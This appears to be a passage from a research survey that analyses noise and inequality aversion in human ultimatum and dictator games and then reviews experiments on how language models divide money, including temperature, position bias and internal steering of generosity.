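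The versions with competition test the combined model more strictly than the ordinary version, where a good fit was to be expected because Fehr and Schmidt had chosen their mixture to match earlier ultimatum games. But when responders competed, errors alone predicted the offers about as well as the combined model did, so those offers could not have shown that the model misdescribed the responders' motives. Fischbacher and colleagues also say that reciprocity would explain competition in the same general way, since a refusal that has no effect doesn't punish anyone. Their results therefore favor a motive to refuse unfair offers over selfish error, but they don't show that the motive is a dislike of inequality.

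A good fit to a group's offers is also weak evidence that each person has a stable α. In the four-game test by Blanco and colleagues, inequality aversion predicted the group's behavior fairly well but often failed to predict individual behavior. Someone may refuse $2 deliberately and still not pursue the same objective in a public goods game.

### What proposers expect

In the ordinary version of the Zurich experiment, no offer would have earned proposers more, on average, than an offer of half the pie. The same problem affects the Dutch data. The table shows what each offer would earn on average, given responders' answers.

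| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responders who accept | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €10.00 | 5% | €0.50 |
| €1.50 | €8.50 | 15% | €1.28 |
| €3.00 | €7.00 | 32% | €2.24 |
| €4.50 | €5.50 | 93% | €5.12 |
| €5.50 | €4.50 | 91% | €4.10 |
| €7.00 | €3.00 | 68% | €2.04 |

A selfish proposer who knew these acceptance rates would offer €4.50, and so would an inequality-averse proposer who wanted the most equal split possible without getting less than the responder. We therefore cannot infer from this offer whether the proposer was selfish or inequality-averse.

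A second problem is that most proposers don't know the acceptance rates. Suppose a selfish proposer believes that 80% of responders would accept €3.00 and 90% would accept €4.50. The proposer then expects to earn €5.60 from the lower offer and €4.95 from the higher one, and so offers €3.00. This choice is correct given the proposer's mistaken belief, and choosing more precisely would not change it, though better information would. An economist who assumes that proposers know the true rates would count it as a large error, because it loses €2.88 on average.

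Bellemare and colleagues asked their 389 ultimatum proposers how many out of 100 people would accept or refuse each offer. The answers differed widely from one another and from the actual rates. For an offer of €4.50, the answers centered around 50% acceptance, but 93% of responders accepted it. However, many proposers correctly expected some people to refuse very generous offers.

Bellemare and colleagues then estimated inequality aversion and errors together, using the choices of proposers, responders and, in a separate game, 268 dictators. In one model they assumed that proposers knew the true acceptance rates, and in another they used proposers' stated beliefs. With stated beliefs, estimated noise was lower, especially for ultimatum proposers, and predicted offers were closer to the real ones. The model that assumed correct beliefs predicted too many offers at both extremes. The inequality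 aversion estimates were broadly similar in both models, partly because dictators and responders don't have to predict anyone's reaction, so their choices help to show what players value separately from what they believe about acceptance.

The stated beliefs are an imperfect measure. Bellemare and colleagues asked for them after proposers had made their offers and did not pay for accuracy, so some people may have answered in ways that justified their offers. Proposers who were asked how many people would accept also gave answers that implied lower acceptance rates than those who were asked how many would refuse. Bellemare and colleagues corrected for this difference in their main model, and noise was also lower when they used the uncorrected answers.

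They used the estimates to predict the choices of a woman under 25 with a university degree and no job, to show how much acceptance risk affects offers. As a dictator, she would give nothing 36% of the time and €4.50 21% of the time. As an ultimatum proposer with the same objective, she would offer nothing only 2% of the time and €4.50 49% of the time. Proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance also tended to be more averse to inequality. Optimism makes a low offer look safer, while inequality aversion makes it less attractive, so a model that treats the two as unrelated can misjudge how strongly each affects offers.

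## What noise means in a language model

Researchers have to infer noise in people's decisions from the choices they make. With a language model, researchers can control part of the noise through the sampling temperature, and for some models they can read the probability of every answer directly. But they use the word "noise" for four different things: random sampling of tokens, sensitivity to irrelevant features of the prompt, errors in reading or calculating payoffs, and variation in the character the model adopts. Setting the temperature to zero reliably removes only the random sampling.

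### Four sources of variation

Sampling makes a model's answers to the same prompt vary, and if the model reasons before answering, sampling affects the reasoning too. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) therefore used only the highest-scoring token when models answered immediately, but tested three temperatures when they reasoned first. At a temperature of zero, the model follows a single line of reasoning, which may contain a mistake.

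Averaging can conceal the effect of how a prompt presents the options. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play matching pennies, in which two players each pick one of two actions. One player earns more if the actions match, and the other earns more if they differ. In a version where neither action had an advantage, Google's Gemma 4 31B reasoned about the game and then chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each action's overall share was 50%, the share expected from random choice.

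A model that misreads the payoffs, for example by mistaking the group's return on a contribution for its own, may contribute everything in every run. If misreading is the cause, contributions should fall when the experimenter writes out what the model would earn at several contribution levels or asks the model to calculate those earnings before choosing.

A model's training text contains many kinds of people, so a prompt can lead the model to adopt the character of a fair negotiator or a ruthless one. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models personality descriptions with five levels of selfishness. As proposers, the models could split €40 evenly or keep €32. They chose the even split 91% of the time at the least selfish level and 17% at the most selfish. In *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, Hedrih (2026)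 describes a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that increased cooperation. These experiments show that a prompt can change a model's character, but they don't show how much the character varies when the prompt doesn't specify one.

If the character varies between runs, decisions within one run should resemble each other more than decisions from different runs. Models also react to their own earlier answers, which weakens this test. When Foster asked six models to choose each of two options with equal probability and showed them their previous choices, five switched options in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions.

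| Source of variation | Same prompt, repeated runs | What changes the answers | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Answers vary independently | Only the random draw | Disappears |
| Presentation | Answers may be identical | Order, labels, wording, irrelevant options | Remains |
| Payoff errors | Answers may be identical | Simpler arithmetic or a list of earnings | Remain, unless the one line of reasoning is correct |
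| Character | Answers vary, but decisions within a run agree | Descriptions of a person or setting | One character for each prompt |

### Sampling as random utility

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats the model's token scores, or logits, as utilities because the sampling rule has the same form as the logit rule.

Suppose token i has a logit z_i and the temperature is τ. Add a random shock τε_i to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. The shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution behind the logit rule, so the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). For a given shock ε_i, write t = e^(−ε_i). The probability that every other token has a lower total than token i is then

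exp(−t Σ_{j≠i} exp((z_j − z_i)/τ)).

Across all possible shocks, t has the density e^(−t). Averaging over t gives

P_i = 1 / Σ_j exp((z_j − z_i)/τ) = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ),

which is the sampling formula from the first section. Drawing a token at temperature τ is therefore mathematically the same as choosing the highest utility after adding noise of size τ.

To connect the logits to an economic objective, Buchanan and Foster assume that

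z_i = κV_i + c,

where V_i is the utility of the outcome that token i stands for, κ is how strongly the logits respond to utility, and c is the same for every token and cancels. The precision λ of a one-token choice is then κ/τ. Halving the temperature doubles λ, although nothing about the model has changed, so estimates of λ are comparable only if they come from the same temperature. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also keeps the two quantities apart and examines how estimated precision responds to the temperature setting.

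The formula also shows why a lower temperature cannot remove presentation effects. Suppose one of two options gains 1 in its logit from being listed first and loses 0.6 from having the worse payoff. The model picks this option 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 83% at 0.25 and always at zero. The temperature divides both effects by the same number, so lowering it makes the model follow the larger effect more often.

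### Tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Each model had to answer with one token, "A" or "B", without reasoning first. For seven models with downloadable parameters, the researchers read the logits directly. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers.

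Most pairs of portfolios appeared in both orders. Suppose the logit of A minus that of B is 3 in one order and 1 after the portfolios swap places. Half the difference between these two values, 1, comes from the portfolios, and half their sum, 2, comes from position. In this example the model picks A both times, whichever portfolio is labeled A.

After this correction, every model passed the test of monotonicity, which requires a model to be more likely to choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity requires a model that ranks portfolio A above B, and B above C, to rank A above C. Four models did this in every case tested, and the lowest rate in the results table is 85.7%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (the accompanying text gives a minimum of 95.7%). Uniformly random answers would do much worse on both tests.

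When both options were the same portfolio, a model that responded only to the portfolios would choose each label half the time, but nine of the twelve models gave the less likely label a probability under 5% on average. Favoring one label doesn't change the payoff when the portfolios are identical, but the same bias affects choices between different ones. The next table shows how often position decided the choice in the seven downloadable models, meaning that they picked the same label in both orders of the portfolios.

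| Type of pair | Average strength of preference (difference in logits) | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better in both respects | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return but higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal in estimated utility | 1.8 | 42% |

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should not change the odds between those two, but it did in every model. Buchanan and Foster score this on a scale where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to a third. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this difference comes from the scale itself, because models whose logits respond more strongly to everything tend to show larger changes in odds. Llama 3.1 8B also had the lowest κ of the twelve models, about one fortieth of Gemma 4's.

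### From logit to utility

The mathematical equivalence holds for any token a model produces, so it isn't enough to show that a model has an economic objective. A model that completes "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a high logit, and we could call that logit a utility, but the model isn't choosing between outcomes. To show an economic objective, we need evidence that logits change when the outcomes change and stay the same when only their description changes.

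Some of the evidence supports treating logits as utilities. A simple utility function, expected return minus β times a measure of risk, explained 89 to 98% of the variation in the seven models' position-corrected logits. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow two chosen values of β, and their method recovered values close to both on portfolio pairs not used in training. This shows that logits can encode a utility function and that the method can find it, but the original models' logits could still mix utility with other things.

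The label itself is one of those other things, because a token can have a high logit if it is common in similar text, whatever it stands for. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens in place of "A" and "B" and found no meaningful difference. The newer models Foster tested were less consistent. When they answered without reasoning, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W, and Qwen3.8 27B chose an action 29 points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F.

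Wording can change the estimated objective too. With Buchanan and Foster's standard prompt, the estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091, but it fell to 0.00015 when they presented the same portfolios in a compact list. The first value implies that the model prefers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% to a 12% return with a standard deviation of 40%, and the second implies the reverse. Both preferences are weak because the model's κ is so small. Gemma 4's attitude to risk was fairly stable, with estimates between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three wordings tested, even though the model treated identical options very differently.

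Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove the position effect. Buchanan and Foster found that it made the effect larger in four of the smaller models and also reversed the effect's direction in one of them. In Foster's experiment, order mattered little for most models that reasoned, provided the payoffs favored one action. But Nemotron still chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies when it played the role of the player who wants the actions to differ.

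### What carries over to gifts and offers

Nobody else gains or loses in the portfolio task, so it cannot show whether a model values another player's money, but its methods also apply to the dictator game. An experimenter can offer the dictator "A: keep $10" and "B: keep $5 and give $5", then swap their order to separate the effect of position from the effect of the money. Adding an option that leaves both players with less would test whether irrelevant alternatives change the odds between the first two options.

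Most social choices resemble the middle row of the table above, because one player gains what the other loses. Perfect scores on clearly better portfolios are therefore weak evidence that gifts are free of noise. The equivalent social test would be a choice between $6 for each player and $5 for each. A selfish, altruistic or inequality-averse player would choose $6, so a model that often chose $5 would probably be misreading the payoffs or reacting to how the options were presented.

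When a model answers "5" to a question about how much to give, the token is both the amount and the label, so the experimenter cannot swap labels while keeping the amount the same. A high logit for "5" may reflect a preference for equality or the frequency of that number in text about sharing. Asking how much to keep doesn't separate these explanations, since the answer for an even split of $10 is still "5". Changing the total to $14 helps more, because the answer for an even split is then "7".

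The models' risk aversion may also affect ultimatum offers directly. All twelve were risk averse in the portfolio task. Suppose a selfish proposer splitting $10 thinks that an offer of $5 is certain to be accepted and an offer of $3 has a 75% chance. The lower offer earns more on average, $5.25 against $5, but a sufficiently risk-averse proposer makes the higher one. It is unclear whether models have the same attitude to risk in bargaining as in investing, and risk aversion cannot explain gifts in a dictator game.

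### Experiments that change the temperature

Ferraz and colleagues ran their ultimatum game at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 and found almost no difference. The average effect was below 0.03 standard deviations. For a choice split evenly between two options, that is less than 1.5 percentage points. By comparison, the personality descriptions accounted for 37% of the variation in proposers' choices.

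This result makes sampling an unlikely source of the average proposer's fairness, but sampling may still affect individual models. If one option's logit is 1 higher than the other's, the model picks it 99% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 78% at 0.8. If the gap is 5, the model picks the higher option more than 99% of the time at both temperatures. Many of the models behaved almost deterministically, and five accepted the unfair €8 offer every time as responders, so changing the temperature could have little effect on their choices. Averaging across models can also hide effects, because a higher temperature makes a usually fair model less fair and a usually selfish one fairer.

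Foster varied the temperature for three models that played matching pennies without reasoning, using 216 versions of the prompt. His results for individual prompts show details that can be lost in the average.

| Model | Temperature | Replies choosing the prompt's less common action | Versions with at least 95% on one action | Replies choosing the first-listed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 | 9.3% | 122 | 64.6% |
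| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.25 | 31.4% | 2 | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 1.5% | 201 | 79.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 6.9% | 152 | 77.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 | 18.4% | 75 | 49.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1 | 36.1% | 0 | 49.9% |

Higher temperatures made the answers to each prompt more varied, as the formula predicts, but hardly changed Gemma 4's bias toward the first-listed action. Qwen3.8's bias toward that action was stronger at the low temperature.

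Earlier experiments fit this pattern. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against opponents who cooperated at different rates. The models' responses to those rates correlated at 0.97 or higher across temperatures. But as opponents cooperated more, GPT-3.5's cooperation rose roughly linearly at high temperature and along a steeper S-shaped curve at low temperature, as we would expect if the same logits were divided by a smaller number. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that in guessing games, temperature barely affected estimates of how many steps ahead models reasoned, although high temperatures produced more incoherent answers.

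Temperature can have a large effect in one game and a small effect in another. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 raised scores in a public goods game from 15.3 to 41.2, while scores in a game about dividing money stayed between 67 and 73. An experimenter therefore needs to check the effect of temperature in each game.

### When the answer never changes

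If a model gives the same answer in 100 runs at a temperature of 1, the chance of any other answer is probably below 3%, so sampling noise cannot explain why the model usually gives that answer. This applies to many generous offers, since Araujo and Uhlig found that models' behavior was predictable given the stakes and the types of player. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers show nothing, because the setting forces the model to give the same answer.

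A constant answer may still be a systematic error. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action 1,440 times. Its choice never varied within a prompt, and the payoffs gave no reason for it. In versions of matching pennies where one action had a larger prize, some models also worked out that they should randomize and then didn't. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities before arguing for a single action. In one, it noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose the action with the larger prize.

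In a separate task, Foster told the models what probability to give each option. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 always chose the more likely option, even when told to choose the other one a third of the time. When it could use a random number generator, its average error across all the probabilities fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.9. The constant answers therefore came from a failure to carry out the instruction, not from sampling noise or a preference for one option.

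Raising the stakes is a poor way to test for errors like these. Under the logit rule with a fixed λ, multiplying the prizes by ten should make choices much more precise, but in Foster's experiment it changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Particular amounts sometimes mattered in ways incentives cannot explain. When Gemma 4 answered without reasoning in one version of the game, it chose the same action 21% of the time with a base prize of $10, 40% with $100 and 25% with $1,000. Foster concludes that the amount acted as part of the presentation, not as an incentive.

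Researchers can estimate a finite λ even from answers that never vary. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) explains that at a temperature of zero, the error term in a random utility model represents unexplained differences between questions. A low λ then means the chosen utility function predicts the language model's answers poorly across prompts. The language model may be misreading some payoffs or reacting to the wording, or it may be following a different objective perfectly.

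Repeating one prompt thousands of times gives a precise estimate of the answer to that prompt, but it cannot separate these possibilities. Evidence about the objective comes from changing the prompt. Foster therefore treated the 12 combinations of labels and order as the independent units when he tested whether models responded to the size of the prize, even though each model had given hundreds or thousands of replies.

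## How language models divide money: gifts, offers and rejections

Araujo and Uhlig varied three features of the ultimatum game to see what affects language models' offers. The pie was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, the partner was a person or another AI model, and the model either played for itself or advised a person who was playing. Six models answered each of the 16 resulting prompts. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions per prompt and later reduced this to 50 because the answers varied so little. In a second set of prompts, they asked for the lowest share the responder should accept.

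| Model | Average offer | Change in offer if the pie grows tenfold (percentage points) | Average minimum acceptable share | Change in minimum if the pie grows tenfold (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | None | 0.2% | None |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | 11.8% | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 | 16.5% | −6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | 10.0% | +2.7 |
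| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | 46.7% | None |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | 36.3% | −4.9 |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the payoff-maximizing benchmark in both roles. On average, every model offered more than the minimum it would have accepted itself. The gap was 7 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 34 for Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the stakes were higher.

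### Playing for itself or advising a person

Offers differ widely between settings, which the averages don't show. The next table gives estimated offers out of $10. The estimates are approximate because they come from a regression that fits a separate straight-line trend across the stakes for each combination of players. Estimates below 0% or above 100% are impossible as offers, so the table shows them as 0% and 100%.

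| Model | For itself, with an AI | For itself, with a person | Advising a person, with an AI | Advising a person, with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 54% | 50% | 10% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 100% | 7% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 78% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 81% | 100% | 85% |

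Llama 3.3 70B gave another AI about 92% of the money when it played for itself, but it advised a person to give only about 7%. The estimated drop is smaller, from 92% to 20%, in a simpler regression that assumes advising a person changes the offer equally in every setting.

The model may value the user's money but not its own. A player that ignores its own stated payoff and places any value on the partner's would give everything away, just as an altruist with a weight of one would. When the model advises a person, the user's payoff replaces its own, so it has a reason to keep some of the money for the user. If so, the large offers need not come from unusual concern for the partner, because the model has no use for the $10.

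But the prompts also differ in wording. Only the advice prompts call the task an "economic problem", which may lead a model towards the textbook answer. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using that phrase in both kinds of prompt, or by telling a model that plays for itself that its winnings will go to the user.

The pattern isn't general either. At $10, Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B told people to give an AI even more than the models themselves gave it, and DeepSeek's model offered human partners about half in both roles.

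### What errors and fixed objectives leave unexplained

Random sampling explains little of this. For four of the models, the stakes and the types of player account for 84 to 94% of the variation in offers. The figures are only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral, whose answers to the same prompt varied more. Araujo and Uhlig don't report the sampling temperature, and if it was zero, constant answers wouldn't be evidence against noise. Mistral's varied answers suggest that its temperature, at least, was above zero. But even Mistral's offers are hard to explain as a selfish player's mistakes, because they averaged more than half of the money.

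Errors that depend on payoffs also don't explain the differences between settings. Giving an AI $5 too much costs the proposer $5 whether the proposer is the model or a person it advises. Yet DeepSeek's model offered 54% in one case and 10% in the other.

Higher stakes moved some offers toward the benchmark, as the logit rule with a fixed precision predicts, but moved others away from it. When Gemma played for itself with another AI, its offer fell from about 50% of $10 to 5% of $10,000. When it advised a person in the same position, its recommended offer rose from 0% to about 86%, even though each percentage point given away cost a thousand times as much at the higher stake.

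The offers above half also contradict linear inequality aversion. Altruism, with a weight above one half on the other player's money, would explain why Llama 3.3 70B gave another AI nearly everything at every stake. Such an altruist would accept any share, and the minimum Llama would accept in the same setting was only 2% at $10. At $10,000, though, its minimum was about 53%, and neither an altruist nor an inequality-averse responder has a reason to refuse half. No fixed weight on the other player's money can therefore explain both what Llama gave and what it would accept.

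### Fear of refusal

When asked to explain their offers, the models mostly cited the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to maximize the chance of a payoff above zero. Many explanations mentioned fairness, but usually as a way to get the offer accepted.

A selfish proposer may offer more to reduce the risk of rejection. Mistral's advice to offer $9 maximizes the proposer's expected earnings if the AI is sure to accept $9 and has less than a one in five chance of accepting $5. These beliefs are very pessimistic, because Mistral asked for 47% on average when it was the responder, so an even split would often have met its request.

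Taken literally, Mistral's explanation describes a different objective, in which the chance of getting something matters but the amount doesn't. That would justify keeping only one cent, but not giving everything away, because the proposer would then get zero even if the responder accepted. Araujo and Uhlig describe Llama 3.3 70B as completely altruistic, for practical purposes, when it plays for itself with another AI, a degree of generosity that fear of refusal wouldn't justify.

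Llama's advice raises another problem for this explanation. The person it advised was splitting the same $10 with the same kind of partner, so the risk of refusal should have been similar. If Llama thought an AI would refuse anything under $9, it would not have told a person to offer 70 cents, unless it believed an AI would accept far less from a person than from another AI.

The explanations are therefore weak evidence of why a model chose its offer. The required format put the explanation before the numbers, so it could have influenced them. But many models kept using the language of fairness while their offers moved away from an even split as the stakes or the partner changed. Some explanations called the ultimatum game "zero-sum", although a refusal leaves both players with nothing, or recommended "tit-for-tat" in a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the stated reasons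 don't reliably show that a model optimized anything, yet they use those reasons to conclude that the generous offers are features of the models and not errors.

Araujo and Uhlig have also changed their emphasis in explaining the generosity. In the January 2026 version, they already called acceptance risk the dominant reason in the models' explanations, but suggested, without testing it, that the generosity might originate in preference training. In the revised abstract, they instead say that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". Both explanations could be true if training made models give too much weight to the risk of refusal.

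### How much money the offers lost

To check whether models maximize the proposer's earnings, Araujo and Uhlig compared what each offer would earn with the most the proposer could have earned. Both amounts depend on the lowest offer the responder would accept. For AI responders, they used the model's own average minimum in the same setting. For human responders, they assumed a threshold of 25% of the pie. They counted every offer at or above the threshold as accepted and every lower offer as rejected.

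By this standard, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 91% of the possible earnings when it split $10 with another AI. Its average loss in this setting was 96% across all stakes, which is large by any plausible threshold.

The assumed thresholds matter more for the other models. When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it lost 8% with an AI and 60% with a person. It offered people about 17 to 19%, which is below the 25% threshold, so many of its offers counted as complete failures. With a threshold of 15%, many of them would have succeeded. When GPT-5 mini advised people who were playing with an AI, its calculated loss was 96%. Its offers and its own minimums both averaged a little under 1% there, so a fraction of a percentage point probably decided whether an offer counted as nearly perfect or worthless.

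DeepSeek's offers of about half to people may be close to the offer that would earn it the most. In the Dutch experiment described earlier, proposers would have earned most by offering 45%. Even splits look wasteful when assuming that people accept 25%, because a proposer who keeps half would then give up a third of what it could have earned by keeping 75%.

### Gifts that nobody can refuse

If a model makes generous ultimatum offers only to avoid refusal, it should give nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested this with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India, whose stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. They told each model that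 it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, and asked each question 150 times at the default temperature.

The table shows simple averages of their results across the five stakes.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
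| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |

The model names here follow the text of Polachek and colleagues' paper, which uses GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The paper's list of queried versions has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead.

Only the five models in the upper half of the table offered more in the ultimatum game, apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest stake. Acceptance risk explains the offers of Opus and DeepSeek-R1 well, since they gave almost nothing when nobody could refuse, but it explains GPT-5.1's less well. If the two games differ only in the risk of refusal, that risk accounts for about 11 of the 45 percentage points GPT-5.1 offered, and the other 34 need another explanation.

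The five models in the lower half are harder to explain. Neither selfishness nor any of the other-regarding objectives described earlier gives a proposer a reason to offer less when the responder can refuse than when it can't. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* that an older model's advice did not respond to strategic risk.

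The prompts may be partly responsible. Both stated that offering the minimum would earn the model the most, and the ultimatum prompt also included an argument that a money-maximizing responder should accept any positive amount. That argument may have lowered ultimatum offers. The dictator prompt called the model a "proposer" and used the word "responder" once, so some models may have mistaken the game for an ultimatum game. Both prompts also began with an instruction to respond as if human, so the answers are poor evidence of what a model would do for itself.

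The share that models gave varied with the amount in ways that no simple objective explains. Sonnet 4.5 gave half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly 20% of 2,000. At each amount, all 300 of its answers were identical, so sampling noise cannot account for the difference. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. The amounts seem to have acted partly as cues in the prompt, as they did in Foster's experiments.

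Nine of the ten models made lower ultimatum offers when told they already had 493 rupees, with drops of up to 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi. This fits acceptance risk, because ending up with nothing matters less to a proposer with savings. An inequality-averse proposer who counted its savings would consider itself further ahead and offer more. But 493 rupees should hardly matter when the amount to be divided is 200,000, and wealth had no significant effect on Andersen's human participants.

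### Half for the other player, and almost any share for itself

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, compared four models with human data from an earlier study. They asked for 100 valid answers per game, without assigning the models a character. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B gave more than people, while Llama 3.1 8B did not give significantly more. As ultimatum proposers, only Qwen offered significantly more than people. A model can therefore be more generous than people in the dictator game without standing out in the ultimatum game, where people raise their offers to avoid refusal.

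GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 in all 100 dictator games, and as a responder it was willing to accept $1 every time. Errors by a selfish player can't explain the gifts, and neither can fear of refusal, because the recipient in a dictator game can't refuse. Fehr and Schmidt's version of inequality aversion doesn't fit either. In their model, a dictator who gives half must have a β (dislike of being ahead) of at least 0.5, and a responder who accepts $1 out of $100 must have an α (dislike of being behind) of about 0.01 or less, but the model doesn't allow β to exceed α.

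Charness and Rabin's utility function allows this combination. A player gives exactly half and accepts every positive offer if they put a weight above one half on the other player's money when ahead and a weight between zero and one half when behind. GPT-4o's choices are therefore compatible with a stable concern for others, but they are equally compatible with the habits of splitting money equally when asked to divide it and accepting money when offered it.

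Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models' divisions follow a stable ranking. Each model made 25 decisions about dividing 100 points with another player at different exchange rates. A consistency score of 1 means the choices satisfy GARP, the condition described earlier, and lower scores mean larger violations. The models averaged 0.968 to 0.999, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 in experiments with people. Each model's context included its earlier answers, which may have helped it stay consistent. When all 25 decisions were in one prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek still scored close to 1, but Llama's score fell to 0.756 and Qwen's to 0.889.

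A model that chooses consistently in one format may choose differently in another. Wang and colleagues replaced the open question in the games with a list of 21 amounts, which significantly changed 55% of the results across the four models and five roles. These included roles in a public goods game and a risk game.

### Changing generosity inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for a common cause of generosity inside Llama 3.1 8B. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% as a dictator, well above the human average of about 28%. They then compared the model's internal activity under pairs of prompts that differed in one word, telling it to be either generous or selfish. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into many simpler components called features.

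Zhang and colleagues used these differences to select 2,048 features. When they kept the generous prompt but set one group of these features to their values under the selfish prompt, gifts fell by 10.3 percentage points. Changing an equally large random sample of other candidate features lowered gifts by only 0.6 points, so the features in the first group influence how much the model gives.

Next, they combined the useful features into one adjustment that they could apply under a neutral prompt. Strengthening it in the generous direction moved dictator gifts towards an even split. Although they derived the adjustment from the dictator game alone, it also raised ultimatum offers and minimum acceptable offers. This suggests that the risk of rejection doesn't fully explain this model's offers, since some of what determines them is also present in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse.

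Altruism would not explain the rise in minimum acceptable offers. A preference for equal division would raise both offers and minimums, and so would a habit of answering with half. Zhang and colleagues found that the features linked to fairness made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely. To rule out a general change in numerical answers, they applied the adjustment to three reasoning puzzles and found almost no effect. But the puzzles have correct answers, so a model's answers to them may be harder to change than its answer about how much to give.

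### Newer models

Some newer models still make generous offers, but the differences between developers are large. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a 2026 comparison, found that Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, offered 40 to 50% in ultimatum games, while the newest OpenAI models it tested offered less. The same difference appeared in a game where both players simultaneously name the share they want. Anthropic's models asked for only 32 to 41%, and OpenAI's newest asked for more.

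Newer models don't always make offers that match the beliefs they are assigned. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned models beliefs such as being greedy or selfless. A later check tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten games per condition. A selfless proposer should have kept 30% or less of the money, but the models did not consistently do so. Ten games per condition are too few to estimate how often the instruction fails.

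### Remembering published experiments

Language models were probably trained on many descriptions of ultimatum games, so they may repeat what people did in them. In the study by Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about how to split 20 rupees drew on such results. It noted that proposers in many experiments offer 30 to 40%, and included the line "I've heard that offers below 20% are often rejected." The model then offered 5 rupees.

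Recall can affect an offer in two ways. A model may copy the usual human offer regardless of its own payoff, or it may use published refusal rates to predict what the responder will accept. A model that uses refusal rates this way may still be entirely selfish. DeepSeek-R1 did some of each. Its reasoning considered both how little it could safely offer and what a typical person would do.

Telling models to act human seems to make them copy human behavior more. Polachek and colleagues began their prompt with such an instruction, then added "Respond as if you are human" just before asking for an answer. The added sentence left payoffs unchanged but raised Kimi's ultimatum offers by 30 percentage points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. It had no effect on GPT-5.1 and lowered Sonnet 4.5's offers by 7 points.

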